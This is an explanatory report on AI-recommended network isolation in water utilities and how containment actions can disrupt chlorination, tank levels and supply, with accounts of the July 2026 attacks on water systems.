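# AI-recommended isolation in water and other utilities: when containing a cyberattack can disrupt the process

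## Isolation actions in a water plant, and how an AI tool comes to recommend one

Water utilities run their plants with operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and chemical feeds. If an intruder gets into those networks, staff try to contain the intrusion, which means stopping it from spreading or doing more harm. One form of containment is isolation, which cuts the network connections of a device, a zone or a whole plant. Isolation differs from a process shutdown, which stops the physical equipment. Security tools that use artificial intelligence (AI) now recommend isolation, and some carry it out without waiting for a person. An office can usually do without one computer for an afternoon, but a water plant has to keep dosing chlorine and filling tanks while the security staff work, and the device they want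 to isolate may control the dosing.

### From the lake to the tap

Plants differ, but CDC's *How Water Treatment Works*, a guide from the US public health agency, describes the usual order of treatment. It begins with coagulation, in which staff add chemicals that bind dirt and other small particles together. Gentle mixing turns these into heavier clumps called flocs, which settle, and the clear water on top passes through filters of sand, gravel or charcoal. Disinfection often comes last. Staff keep a little chlorine or a similar chemical in the water when it leaves the plant, and this residual continues to kill germs in the pipes. Ultraviolet light and ozone work well inside the plant but do not disinfect water in the pipes.

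Winnipeg's water treatment plant in Canada is large, designed to produce up to 418 million litres a day. *Water Treatment Plant User Requirement Specification* (Toulson, Tang and Banos, 2010) describes its controls pump by pump. An aqueduct brings water from Shoal Lake to a reservoir, and four pumps lift it into the plant. The plant adds acid and an iron coagulant, uses air to float off the clumps that form (flocs) instead of letting them sink, treats the water with ozone and passes it through eight carbon filters. After chlorination, the water enters a two-part store called the clearwell. Five pumps then send it through ultraviolet treatment to reservoirs in the city.

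In the chlorine step, the sensor is an analyser at the outlet of the contact tank, where it measures how much chlorine remains in the water after the chlorine has had time to act. The controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a fixed control loop. It sets the speed of a dosing pump using the total flow out of the eight filters and the analyser's reading. The PLC raises the dose as soon as the flow increases, then uses the reading to correct any remaining error. Staff can watch the dosing flow and change the pump speed on the operator screen, often called the human-machine interface (HMI). If the pump fails, a standby pump starts at the same speed. If both fail, the control system shuts the plant down.

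Each item of equipment at Winnipeg has three modes. In automatic, the PLC runs it. In remote manual, an operator starts and stops it from the control system's screens. In local manual, someone uses the switches at the motor starter. Remote manual depends on the network between the screens and the PLC, so isolation disables it first.

### Controllers, zones and levels

A utility has many such loops, some of them at pumping stations far from the main works. Operators watch and command many controllers, often at remote sites, through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, a control centre may typically poll a remote site every 5 or 60 seconds, while control loops run on cycles of milliseconds to minutes. The local PLC handles the fast control. When the link fails,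 operators may suffer loss of view (they can no longer see the process) or loss of control (they can no longer command it), but the loop itself may well keep running.

Engineers commonly sort all this equipment into network levels using the Purdue model. Joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, uses a version with sensors and actuators at Level 0, PLCs at Level 1, and SCADA and operator screens at Level 2. Level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian, a database of past readings, and Levels 4 and 5 are the office and business networks. Utilities group devices into zones based on these levels and put firewalls between the zones. NIST advises firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer cannot connect directly to a PLC.

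*Control Narratives* (Elimban, 2025) specifies the controls for a chlorine store at one of Winnipeg's pumping stations. A PLC receives the field signals directly and runs the ventilation. It reaches both the local screen and SCADA through a single connection to a network switch in the main control panel. If someone disabled that connection during a suspected attack, the PLC would still be connected to the fans, but operators would lose their remote view of the store and apparently the view on the local screen too.

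Security priorities depend on the equipment being protected. Information security programs typically rank confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. According to NIST, operational technology (OT) programs put safety first, then availability, with confidentiality last, and any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. Mustard and Schultz (2023), in *What Every Operator Needs to Know About Operational Technology Cybersecurity*, attribute some disputes between office-technology and plant staff to this difference in ranking. The people who build OT systems also strongly favor keeping them running. One practitioner in *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), a study of Croatian system integrators, said that after an attack they would most likely deal with the immediate problem first and leave the root cause for later.

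### Containment, from mildest to strongest

The table below orders the common actions by how much they take away from the people running the plant.

| Action | What changes | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|
| Log more | Servers and network devices keep fuller records | Little, apart from capacity on old devices |
| End a remote session | A gateway drops one outside connection | The engineer or vendor on that connection |
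| Revoke a credential | The login server refuses one account | Access for everyone who uses the account |
| Block one traffic flow | A firewall drops packets between two addresses | Whatever function used that flow |
| Isolate a workstation | A switch disables the machine's port | One operator screen or engineering station |
| Cut the office–plant link | A firewall closes the boundary above Level 3 | Remote access and any service that runs on the office side |
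| Isolate a controller | A switch or firewall cuts a PLC off from Level 2 | View and command of the equipment behind it |
| Stop the process | An operator or PLC stops pumps and feeds | Production |

The order is approximate. NIST notes that OT sites may use shared credentials. Where a whole shift logs in with one account, revoking it could do more damage than isolating a single workstation. Some actions also belong in more than one row. In the experiments in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026), the basic response is a reset, which reboots a machine, renews its credentials and changes its network address at once.

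### How one alert becomes a command

Le and Stadler built a software replica of a small water system, with two tanks, two PLCs, two operator-screen servers and an engineering workstation. The attacker starts in the office network and works towards the tanks. A switch copies its traffic to an intrusion detection system, which counts the packets sent in each 30-second period between the subnets, between each supervisory machine and the office network, and between each PLC and the supervisory machines. The defending software receives only these counts, so its calculation doesn't include tank levels.

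Suppose the count between the office network and the engineering workstation jumps. An ordinary anomaly detector would report its distance from the normal range as an anomaly score. But the replica's normal traffic also varies, because staff use the same machines for routine work, so one high count is weak evidence of an attack. Le and Stadler's stronger method combines the counts over time into a belief, a set of probabilities for how far the attacker has got on each machine and whether each tank still works normally.

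The tool next labels what the attacker seems to be doing, usually with a term from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. It might label a burst of connection attempts against the workstation as reconnaissance or as an attempt to guess passwords. The label matters because it suggests how close the attacker is to affecting the process. An attacker who is only scanning still has several steps to go before reaching a tank, whereas one who has studied how the workstation commands the PLCs has one.

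The tool then weighs that forecast against the penalty for acting. In Le and Stadler's simplest rule, a workstation carries a penalty of 3.5 if the attacker has already studied its link to the PLCs, and zero if it is untouched. If the software puts the probabilities at 60 and 40 per cent, the expected penalty is 2.1. With the threshold set at 2, the penalty for resetting the machine, the rule recommends a reset.

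Finally, the recommendation has to become an instruction a device can carry out. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) gives an example from an office network, where ransomware on a server was contacting an outside address. The first item in the response plan is to unplug the server's network cable and add a rule on the main switch or firewall that blocks outbound traffic to that address. For the water plant's workstation, the equivalent would be a firewall rule blocking its address or a command to disable its switch port.

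This chain leaves out the machine's role in the water process. Gao and colleagues score a plan by the minutes it takes to reach full recovery. Isolating a host takes a few seconds and a system scan about half an hour, so isolation adds very little to the score. Le and Stadler do penalize each reset, since it can interrupt operations, and they set the penalty for a corrupted tank at 10. But the reset penalty is the same whether the tank is half full or about to overflow, and they list operational safety among the things their model does not yet consider.

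### Four kinds of tool

Fixed rules are the oldest kind. An engineer writes the condition and the response in advance, so the same input always gives the same output. At Winnipeg's chlorine store, for example, when a detector in the storage or scale room signals a gas leak, the PLC turns off the room's exhaust fans and starts a scrubber that cleans the air. A firewall rule similarly applies a preset response to packets that meet a condition.

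An anomaly detector builds a statistical picture of normal traffic or sensor readings and flags departures from it, so it doesn't need a list of known attacks. This method suits plants better than offices because, according to NIST, operational technology (OT) traffic is more repeatable and predictable. Encrypted traffic can still cause a false alarm or hide a real attack. A detector produces only a score, so vendors attach a response to it. *Darktrace Leads in Real-Time OT Threat Monitoring*, a promotional article in IT Supply Chain, describes one such product as slowing a single connection or isolating a compromised workstation within seconds while permitted traffic continues. This is the seller's description, and the article gives no test results to support it.

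Learned response policies produce the action itself. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out responses in thousands of simulated attacks and gradually favours those that lower the total penalty. Experts don't write the rules, but they still set the penalties and build the simulator, and a policy can only be as sound as those. Le and Stadler say that their model holds for one system configuration and the types of attack they studied.

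Language-model agents take in logs and alerts as text and write a plan. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on 50,000 examples of incidents and answers. At each step, their agent drafts several candidate actions, simulates the recovery after each, and selects the one with the shortest expected recovery time. If the next alerts differ from the predicted ones, the agent updates its estimate of the attack and plans again. This design is meant to address two known faults of language models in this work, which are that they propose plausible but wrong actions and lose track of earlier findings in a long incident. Developers also usually build some randomness into these models, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, so a control room may get different advice from the same alert. According to the agencies, language models are used mostly at Levels 4 and 5, on data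 that may come from the plant, and predictive models are used at the levels below.

### Four degrees of authority

How a tool arrives at an action is one matter and what it may do about it is another. Any of these tools can run at any of four settings:

- Advise. The tool displays a recommendation, and a person who agrees with it carries out the action separately.
- Act after approval. The tool prepares the command and holds it at an approval gate, a point at which a named person must accept it.
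- Act unless vetoed. The tool announces the command and carries it out after a set delay if nobody stops it.
- Act alone. The tool carries out the command at once and reports afterwards.

Requiring approval for an isolation and allowing a veto lead to different results when nobody answers. If a request for approval goes unanswered at three in the morning, the network stays as it was, whereas a workstation is cut off if a veto notice goes unanswered.

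Existing products already cover much of this range. *Autonomous response stops a runaway Trickbot intrusion*, by the vendor Darktrace, describes an intrusion at a public administration body. When the tool detected the compromised server, the customer had it set to act only with human confirmation. SecurityBrief UK reports that a newer version of Nozomi Arc, security software for computers in industrial networks, blocks and contains threats automatically in real time. Plants also already have rules that act without human approval, such as the one that starts the chlorine scrubber. Few engineers would want that rule to wait for approval, because they fixed its trigger and effect in advance. A learned policy or a language model with the same authority is harder to accept, because nobody has written down everything it might do.

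The argument for speed is that a physical process keeps changing while people decide what to do. *RISK* (2026), which presents a method for auditing industrial control systems, describes a tank that overflows even though the system detects the attack and responds correctly. The attacker had raised the inflow and reduced the drainage before the alarm, and the level kept rising between control cycles until recovery came too late. Waiting for a person to read an alert would have added minutes. However, the recovery in that case acts on the process, and cutting the network connection faster would not by itself have lowered the water.

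The argument for caution is that a false alarm can lead a tool to isolate a healthy controller, quickly causing part of the disruption an attacker would have wanted. NIST warns that a loss of communications can itself trigger a plant's fail-safe responses. Official guidance tends to support keeping a person in the loop for active control. NIST suggests that some utilities place intrusion prevention systems, which block traffic automatically, at the boundary with the office network, where a mistaken block is less likely to affect the pumps.

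## How isolating or stopping equipment can harm a treatment process

The damage from a mistaken block depends on what the equipment behind it does when signals stop. Engineers can work out much of this in advance from the control program, the wiring and the tank sizes. Disconnecting an operator's display may change nothing for hours, while resetting a controller can stop a pump within a second.

### The operator screen loses its controller

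The PLC usually keeps the chlorine dose matched to the flow if the flow meters and chlorine analyser are connected directly to it. In *OT Containment Strategies*, Niedermaier (2026) generalises from this that containment should block traffic from the screens but leave the path between the PLC and its field devices untouched. These are teaching notes written with AI assistance, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with NIST's account of local control.

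When isolation cuts the control room off from the PLCs, operators can no longer adjust treatment from there. If a storm muddies the river, for example, an operator would normally raise the coagulant dose. Without that change, the PLC keeps feeding the dose set for clearer water, and more particles reach the filters. A chemical tank can run empty because no one receives its low-level alarm. Some utilities also run slower calculations on the SCADA server, such as choosing which pumps fill a reservoir overnight, and these stop when the connection is cut.

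If the attack is real, the intruder may have lowered the chlorine target before the connection was cut. The PLC will then hold the lower target, and the operator will have lost the easiest way to notice and correct it. Niedermaier recommends comparing the controller's program with a known good copy. The notes also list a milder option, a read-only mode in which the screens still receive readings but nobody can send commands through them. This suits a plant whose firewall can distinguish readings from commands.

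### One controller loses another

Treatment stages depend on their neighbours. *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs (full version)* (2020) describes a row of tanks in which each PLC monitors the level of its own tank. It sends a request to the upstream controller to turn on its pump when the level is low, and to turn it off when the level is high. The paper also describes malware that empties a tank by stopping water from arriving and keeping the outlet open. A firewall rule that blocked the PLC's request for water would also prevent the tank from refilling.

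A tank can overflow if a request to close its inlet valve is lost. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) simulates the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore that researchers use for security experiments. In one run, the second tank's controller repeatedly asks the first controller to close a valve. The first controller, which is under attack, never closes it, and the second tank overflows. If an isolation rule blocked those requests, even an uncompromised first controller would leave the valve open unless its program had a time limit.

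A less obvious fault can occur when isolation cuts the link that carries measurements to a PLC. The PLC often stores the last value it received, and its program may keep using that value. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes an attack on the physical SWaT plant that held a tank's level reading at 790 mm while the real level fell. At 150 mm the tank no longer had enough water to send on, and its pump was at risk of running dry. An attacker forged this reading, but a value frozen by a cut link would have the same effect on the program.

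In *Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System*, Adepu, Palleti and colleagues (2019) caused an overflow and a water shortage on a scaled-down copy of a city's distribution network by changing one reading. They lowered the reading for a raw-water tank from 48 to 40 per cent, which the control program treats as very low. The controller opened the tank's inlet and stopped sending water on to an elevated tank, so the raw-water tank overflowed. The elevated tank kept supplying consumers until it fell from 50 to 35 per cent, the level the program treats as empty. Consumers lost their water about 40 minutes after the change. The same sequence could happen in a city, but not with the same timing, because the raw-water tanks in the experiment hold only 2,500 litres each.

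Programmers can guard against stale values with a heartbeat, a counter that the sending PLC keeps increasing. If the counter stops increasing for, say, ten seconds, the receiving PLC discards the old reading and switches to a fallback, such as a float switch wired directly to it. This works only if someone has installed the float switch and programmed the PLC to use it.

### Chlorine doses when the flow reading freezes

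The dose of a chemical is the feed rate divided by the water flow. Suppose a plant treats 400 m³ of water an hour with 1.5 mg/L of chlorine. One mg/L equals one gram per cubic metre, so the chlorine pump feeds 600 grams an hour. An isolation rule cuts the flow signal, and the pump holds its last rate. Evening demand then drops and the flow falls to 100 m³/h. The pump still feeds 600 grams an hour, now into a quarter of the water, so the dose rises to 6 mg/L.

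The US limit for chlorine in drinking water is 4.0 mg/L, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024). The limit applies to an average of the residual, which is lower than the dose, so a dose of 6 mg/L does not necessarily breach it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2007), in wording still in force, requires a utility to average all its samples for each month and then, every quarter, to average the months of the past year. If 29 of a month's 30 samples read 1.5 mg/L and one reads 6, the month's average is 1.65 mg/L, and the annual average rises from 1.50 to about 1.51. The legal limit is therefore nearly useless as a trigger for an alarm or an automatic stop, and a plant needs its own, much tighter limit on each reading.

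Underdosing worries engineers more than overdosing, because it lets germs through. If the flow signal freezes at night, when the flow is 100 m³/h and the pump feeds 150 grams of disinfectant an hour, the pump will still feed 150 grams an hour when the flow returns to 400 m³/h in the morning. The dose then falls to under 0.4 mg/L, and the water may use up all of that before it reaches the first customer.

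If the chlorine analyser still reports to the PLC, the PLC will correct part of either error, but with a delay because the analyser is downstream of the contact tank. Minnesota's design rules require plants to proportion the chemical feed to the flow and to install devices that prevent siphoning (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2014). Without such a device, a chemical line can drain into the water by itself when pumps stop and the pressure in a pipe falls.

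Many plants add an interlock, a rule that lets the chemical pump run only while water is flowing. Swimming pool accidents give some idea of what happens without one. *Inhalational Chlorine Injuries at Public Aquatic Venues* (Wilken, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2017) describes an incident at a Californian water park where the main circulation pump had been off for about 16 hours. An equipment fault defeated the interlock, and the chemical controller fed about 81 gallons of chlorine solution and 2 gallons of acid into the still pipe. When staff restarted the pump, chlorine gas came out into the pool and 34 people fell ill. In all nine pool incidents that the investigators reviewed, equipment or staff had fed chemicals while the circulation pump was off. Gas formed because a pool feeds acid and chlorine into the same line. Winnipeg adds its acid well upstream of its chlorine, so gas is much less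 likely there, but heavily chlorinated water could still leave the plant on restart.

### Lost contact time

Chlorine also needs time to work. Engineers measure disinfection by CT, the concentration of chlorine multiplied by the minutes it spends in contact with the water. EPA's *Disinfection Profiling and Benchmarking* (2020), a manual from the US Environmental Protection Agency, sets out the calculation:

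CT = C × T, where T = (volume ÷ peak hourly flow) × baffling factor

C is the residual in mg/L at the end of the stage. The baffling factor corrects for water that takes a shortcut from inlet to outlet. It ranges from 0.1 for an open tank without internal walls to 1.0 for a long pipe, where all the water moves at the same speed.

The manual's example is a clearwell 40 feet across with at least 30 feet of water in it. It holds 282,000 gallons (about 1,070 m³), and the peak flow is 347 gallons a minute (about 79 m³/h). Dividing the volume by the flow gives 813 minutes. Because the tank has no baffles, only a tenth of that, 81.3 minutes, counts as contact time. Multiplying the contact time by the manual's residual of 0.8 mg/L gives a CT of about 65 mg·min/L.

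The Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* lists a CT of 145 for inactivating 99.9 per cent of *Giardia*, a parasite fairly resistant to chlorine, at the example's temperature of 0.5 °C and pH of 6. The clearwell achieves less than half of that, but the plant's filters also count towards the 99.9 per cent. According to *The CT Method* (2020), a guide from North Carolina's environment department (NC DEQ), US plants that draw on surface water must remove or inactivate 99.9 per cent of *Giardia* and 99.99 per cent of viruses. In tables from the State of Maine, disinfection alone has to achieve the full 99.9 per cent only if a system has permission not to filter.

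Suppose an isolation command stops the pumps that fill this clearwell while the pumps to the city keep running. Once the depth has dropped from 30 feet to 10, the contact time is 27 minutes and CT is about 22. If log inactivation is proportional to CT, as is usually assumed, the chlorine now inactivates about 64 per cent of the *Giardia*, down from about 95 per cent. The dose and the residual have not changed, so a tool that checked only the chlorine analyser would not detect the problem.

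The effects of flow and dose errors also multiply. In the morning case above, the flow quadruples, which cuts both the dose and the contact time to a quarter. CT therefore drops to a sixteenth, even before counting the chlorine that the water uses up. The CT needed also depends on the water's acidity. In the Canadian table, the CT needed at 0.8 mg/L rises from 145 at pH 6 to 246 at pH 7.5, so isolating the acid feed controller can weaken disinfection even if the chlorine dose doesn't change.

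### A controller resets

A PLC that reboots stops running its program, usually for a few seconds to a few minutes. The equipment it commands then goes to its fail state, which is what it does when it loses its signal or controller. It may stop, keep running, hold the last value or move to a set position. Engineers choose the fail state through settings on the PLC's output card and on the electronic drive that controls a pump's speed, and sometimes by fitting a valve with a spring that pushes it open or shut. These choices can conflict. For example, an output card may drop its signal to zero while the drive is set to hold its last speed when the signal is lost.

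No setting is safe in all conditions, as these typical cases suggest.

| Equipment | If it stops or closes | If it keeps its last setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pump into the plant | The clearwell drains while the city pumps run | Tanks overfill when demand drops |
| Chlorine pump | Water passes without disinfection unless the flow stops too | The dose drifts as the flow changes |
| Tank inlet valve | The tank empties | The tank overflows if the valve was open |
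| Pump to the city | Pressure falls | The clearwell may run low |
| Sewage lift pump | Sewage backs up | The pump may run dry |

Having a chlorine pump shut off when it fails is a good choice only if the water stops too. At Winnipeg, resetting the chlorine PLC might register in the rest of the control system as a failure of both chlorine pumps. That would trigger the plant's automatic shutdown, so an action aimed at one device would stop the whole plant.

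When a PLC restarts, settings that it does not keep in permanent memory return to their defaults. A filter's half-finished cleaning sequence may not resume at the right step, and several pumps may start together. A reboot also may not remove an intruder's changes, because the PLC may restart from memory that holds the altered program. Niedermaier warns against power-cycling or stopping a suspect PLC before someone has assessed the process, since even a modified program may be keeping the plant safe.

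### A remote tank or pump loses its link

Many tanks stand on hills some distance from the pumps that fill them, and their level readings reach the pump controller by radio or mobile network. If a security tool cuts that link, the controller stops receiving readings. Depending on its settings, it then stops the pump, leaves it running, or falls back on a timer or a local pressure switch.

The time staff would have can be estimated for an example tank that can hold 1,000 m³ and contains 600 m³. Customers draw 150 m³/h, and the utility wants to keep 250 m³ in reserve for fires and pressure.

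- If the pumps fail off, the tank can lose 350 m³ before it reaches the reserve. At 150 m³/h this takes 2 hours 20 minutes.
- If the pumps fail on at 250 m³/h, the tank gains 100 m³ an hour. It has room for 400 m³, so it overflows after 4 hours.

These times vary greatly with demand. If the link fails just before a morning peak of 300 m³/h, the tank reaches its reserve in 1 hour 10 minutes. If demand falls to 50 m³/h overnight, the tank overflows after 2 hours. A tool that recommends cutting the link could calculate these times quickly if it had the tank level, the demand and the fail state of the pumps.

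A simple local rule can prevent both outcomes. Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu (2026), in *Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks*, simulated pump outages on standard model networks. In the smaller network, Net1, the pump starts when the tank level falls below about 33.5 m and stops when it rises above about 42.7 m. In early versions of the experiment, this rule restarted a pump that was supposed to stay off, so the researchers had to suppress the rule. A real pumping station has the same protection only if it still receives the level signal, which often travels over the link that the tool would cut.

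### The whole plant stops

Once the plant stops, customers depend on stored water. Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu held pumps off for 4 or 12 hours in two networks, under several combinations of demand and source level. In Net1, which has one pump and one tank, the 4-hour outage left no demand unmet, but the 12-hour outage left an average of 819 m³ unmet when the utility took no action to reduce the shortfall. Shortening the outage from 12 hours to 6 cut the shortfall to 68 m³ because the tank covered most of the shorter gap. Asking customers to use 8 per cent less water still left 732 m³ unmet. The larger network, Net3, has three tanks and two pumps and met all demand even in the 12-hour case.

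Supply returned in every run after the outage, but pressure took longer to settle. Pressure counted as recovered once it had stayed within 0.5 m of the no-outage run for an hour, yet in 65 of 192 runs it later left that range again. A plant can therefore look recovered before its tanks and pumps have returned to their normal cycle. This isn't necessarily dangerous, since a tank may simply be filling at a different time of day. The simulations do not cover water quality.

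When pressure in a water pipe drops, groundwater or sewage around the pipe can enter through cracks that normally leak clean water out. Ercumen, Gruber and Colford (2014), in *Water Distribution System Deficiencies and Gastrointestinal Illness*, explain that contamination requires both a loss of pressure and an opening, such as a leak or a faulty connection to a non-drinking supply. Their pooled analysis found that people who had a temporary water outage were about 3.3 times as likely to report stomach illness (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 7.2).

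The interval is wide, and the studies concern ordinary network faults, not cyber incidents. Where a burst main caused the outage, the pipe was open as well as short of pressure, so the figure may overstate the risk from stopping pumps alone. The mechanism is still the same. *Sewage intrusion into drinking water distribution systems*, a review, summarises modelling in which the two strongest influences on infection risk were the extent of the low-pressure events and the number of germs in the intruding water.

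A chlorine residual in the pipes gives some protection, though Ercumen and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much. US rules, in a copy on CustomsMobile, let utilities raise chlorine above the usual limit for as long as they need to deal with contamination, for example after a line break. Staff can do this only if they can control the chlorine pump, and a broad isolation may have cut off their access to it.

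Stopping the flow too quickly can also damage the pipes. When moving water halts suddenly, a pressure wave travels along the main. The textbook estimate of the wave's height, in metres of water, is the wave speed times the change in the water's speed, divided by gravity. In a stiff pipe the wave travels at roughly 1,000 m/s, so halting water that moves at 1 m/s gives a surge of about 100 m, or 10 times atmospheric pressure. This estimate applies when the water stops before the wave can travel to the far end and back, which takes 4 seconds in a 2 km main. A person who closes a valve over several minutes avoids most of the surge. A pump that loses its run signal does not slow the water this gradually, and the wave it sends down the main begins as a drop in pressure, which can draw in dirty water at high points. Surge tanks and slow-closing valves reduce the danger and work without a network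 connection, but not every main has them.

None of these calculations includes a probability. The tank calculation gives the hours until an overflow but doesn't estimate how many utilities have pumps set to fail on, and Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu imposed their outages without estimating their likelihood. Those estimates have to come from incident records and, for a single site, from tests in which staff unplug a link during planned maintenance and observe the equipment.

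### Sewage, gas, electricity and heat

A wastewater works cannot stop sewage from arriving. Sewage collects in a chamber called a wet well, and pumps lift it towards treatment. If the chamber has 40 m³ to spare and receives 120 m³/h (again an illustrative case), stopping the pumps causes it to overflow into a street, a basement or a river after 20 minutes. Heavy rain shortens that time where storm drains share the sewer. At the works, the bacteria that break down the waste need air from blowers. If a containment action stops the blowers, treatment gets worse over the following hours, even though the water keeps moving.

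In a gas network, the compressed gas in the pipes can cover a short interruption. If pressure falls too low, however, burners and pilot lights go out. Staff then have to shut off the gas to each property and check it before they restore the supply, which can take days.

Electricity supply must match demand from second to second, so a mistaken shutdown at a large power station affects the whole grid at once. However, the relays that disconnect faulty lines act locally within a fraction of a second, and most keep working when the control centre can no longer monitor the grid.

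District heating, which pipes hot water to buildings, tolerates short interruptions best because buildings take hours to cool. Isolating a pump matters much more in January than in May.

### Running the plant by hand

Plans for isolation usually rely on manual operation, running equipment by hand or from local panels without the supervisory system. EPA's incident checklist (2024) advises utilities to switch to manual operation if necessary, but this works only if the equipment allows it. Minnesota's design rules (*Minnesota Administrative Rules*, Justia) require automatic chemical feeds to be able to revert to manual control. A plant elsewhere may have replaced its panel switches with a touchscreen that depends on the same network as the rest of the plant.

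The operator also needs readings. In the illustrative plant above, supplying 600 grams of chlorine an hour takes 4.8 litres an hour of a solution that contains 125 grams per litre. When the flow is 100 m³/h, the right setting is 1.2 litres an hour. To choose the right setting at the pump, the operator needs a flow gauge that works without the network, a printed dose table and a portable chlorine test. They also have to repeat the check, which the PLC did continuously, whenever the flow changes.

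Running a plant manually requires enough qualified staff. BlackBerry's *When water utility cyber incident goes sideways*, a vendor blog post written as a first-person account, describes a small utility that cuts its remote access and switches to manual operation. Staff feed chemicals by hand, and a certified person has to log the residual every two hours. Three people qualify, but one is in another state. There is no night shift, and the app for arranging cover runs on the network the manager has just cut. The post cites no source that would let a reader check the story, so it is best read as an illustration, but the arithmetic is realistic. Two people covering every reading around the clock would each work 12 hours a day.

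Crews also need time to travel between remote sites. Suppose a utility has eight sites, each 20 minutes' drive from the next, and each needs 10 minutes' work. One crew would take 4 hours to complete a round. The tank in the earlier example reaches its reserve in 2 hours 20 minutes, so the crew has to know which site to visit first, or the utility has to station someone there, as Niedermaier advises for critical equipment. In July 2026, the city of Plymouth returned to manual field operations after losing the mobile link to its remote sites, according to Copia's *Water week July 2026* (2026).

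Local switches can also bypass protection. In automatic mode, a PLC may stop a pump when a tank is full or when no water is flowing past the chlorine feed. Turning the switch to manual often disables those rules, leaving only the interlocks wired directly into the motor circuit. Two of the nine pool incidents that Wilken and colleagues reviewed involved a chemical controller that someone had manually bypassed. Before a utility relies on manual operation as its fallback, staff need to know which interlocks will still work and who will watch for the conditions that the others detected.

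## What happened when utilities isolated, shut down or misread an alarm

In late July 2026, dozens of American water utilities had to fall back on manual operation at almost the same time. On 26 and 27 July, attackers struck the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (The Hacker News, 2026). By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). IT Brew's *What should IT take away from cyberattacks on water infrastructure?* puts the number of states at 12 or more. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA later counted over 100 internet-exposed water systems targeted that month. US intelligence agencies think Iran was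 likely behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

In incidents like these, the attacker causes some of the harm, and the response may add to it or prevent more. Estimates of how much harm the response prevented are usually guesses, because nobody can observe harm that didn't happen.

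The July 2026 attacks are unusually informative about isolation because the attackers in effect isolated the controllers, which is one of the strongest steps a defender can take. They reached PLCs that utilities had left open to the internet, mostly through cellular modems, then changed each device's network address and set a password on it. The control room could no longer reach the PLC at its old address, and staff who found the device couldn't log in to change it back. CISA (2026) describes this in its alert as disconnecting the PLCs.

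A utility that isolates its own PLC loses view and control much as it would in these attacks, although it still has the password and hasn't tampered with the program. At least one organisation told the FBI that it had found altered programs at several sites after the attacks. Much the same factors determine the damage in both cases. According to the FBI and EPA, the effects of the attacks depended on the model of PLC, whether it only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Some utilities lost pressure and some had flooding.

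### Who stopped Braham's plant

Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, had the clearest outage in Minnesota. On the Monday morning, its operator noticed that the water tower needed filling but the well wasn't running. The mayor told MPR News that there was power but nothing was directing the water. The city announced at 9:34 a.m. that the plant was offline for an unknown reason, and said it was running again just under two hours later, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant*.

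Accounts differ on who shut the plant down. MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) quotes a city statement that the attackers shut down the operating controls, which stopped both the well and the plant. McLaughlin (2026) writes in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* that crews took the plant offline while they looked for the cause of a failed pump. WNOV (2026) adds that officials shut down the city's whole computer system to cut off outside access.

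These accounts could all be true if the attack stopped the well and staff then shut down what was still running. The city's version deserves the most weight because it comes from the people who run the plant and the mayor's account of the well stopping supports it. However, the city has an interest in blaming the attackers for the whole outage, and none of the accounts includes a timestamped log, so it is unclear how much of the outage the staff's response caused.

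Accounts of the recovery also differ. McLaughlin writes that workers restored the flow by taking manual control of the pump. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*, citing CBS News, says they isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. For a few hours the city asked residents to use less water. Nobody lost supply, because the tower usually holds enough for two days. A two-hour outage would use about 4 per cent of that, though the tower was already due for a refill.

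The drawbacks of the response lasted longer. The mayor said that a week later the plant was still off the internet, and the two people in the public works department had to be inside the building to change anything about the treatment (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, 2026).

### How other utilities kept running

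In Plymouth, 14 sewage lift stations went offline at about 12:30 a.m. on a Monday, and two water towers stopped sending pressure readings. The city then disconnected everything from the public internet and ran the system entirely by hand, Michael Thompson, the director of public works, said in CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026). Crews restored the links on Tuesday afternoon, according to City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026), so the city ran the system by hand for about a day and a half. Water levels and quality didn't change. The sewers were the greater danger, and Thompson said wastewater could have backed up into basements if staff had taken longer to notice the outage.

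The Coweta County Water Authority in Georgia temporarily lost contact with its PLCs around midnight. Its chief executive told WSB-TV that the authority shut down its automated system as a precaution and switched to manual operation. The attackers also tried to move valves but failed. WSB-TV didn't report whether they failed before or after the shutdown, so it is unclear whether the shutdown stopped them.

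Customers did lose water in Clayton County, also in Georgia, when a pump station failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July. Pressure fell or disappeared in the north of the county until crews restored it at around 4 a.m. A week later the water authority announced that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to the disruption", according to WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*.

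The table gives a rough division of the harm, including Maple Plain, a small Minnesota city whose attackers disrupted some automated controls.

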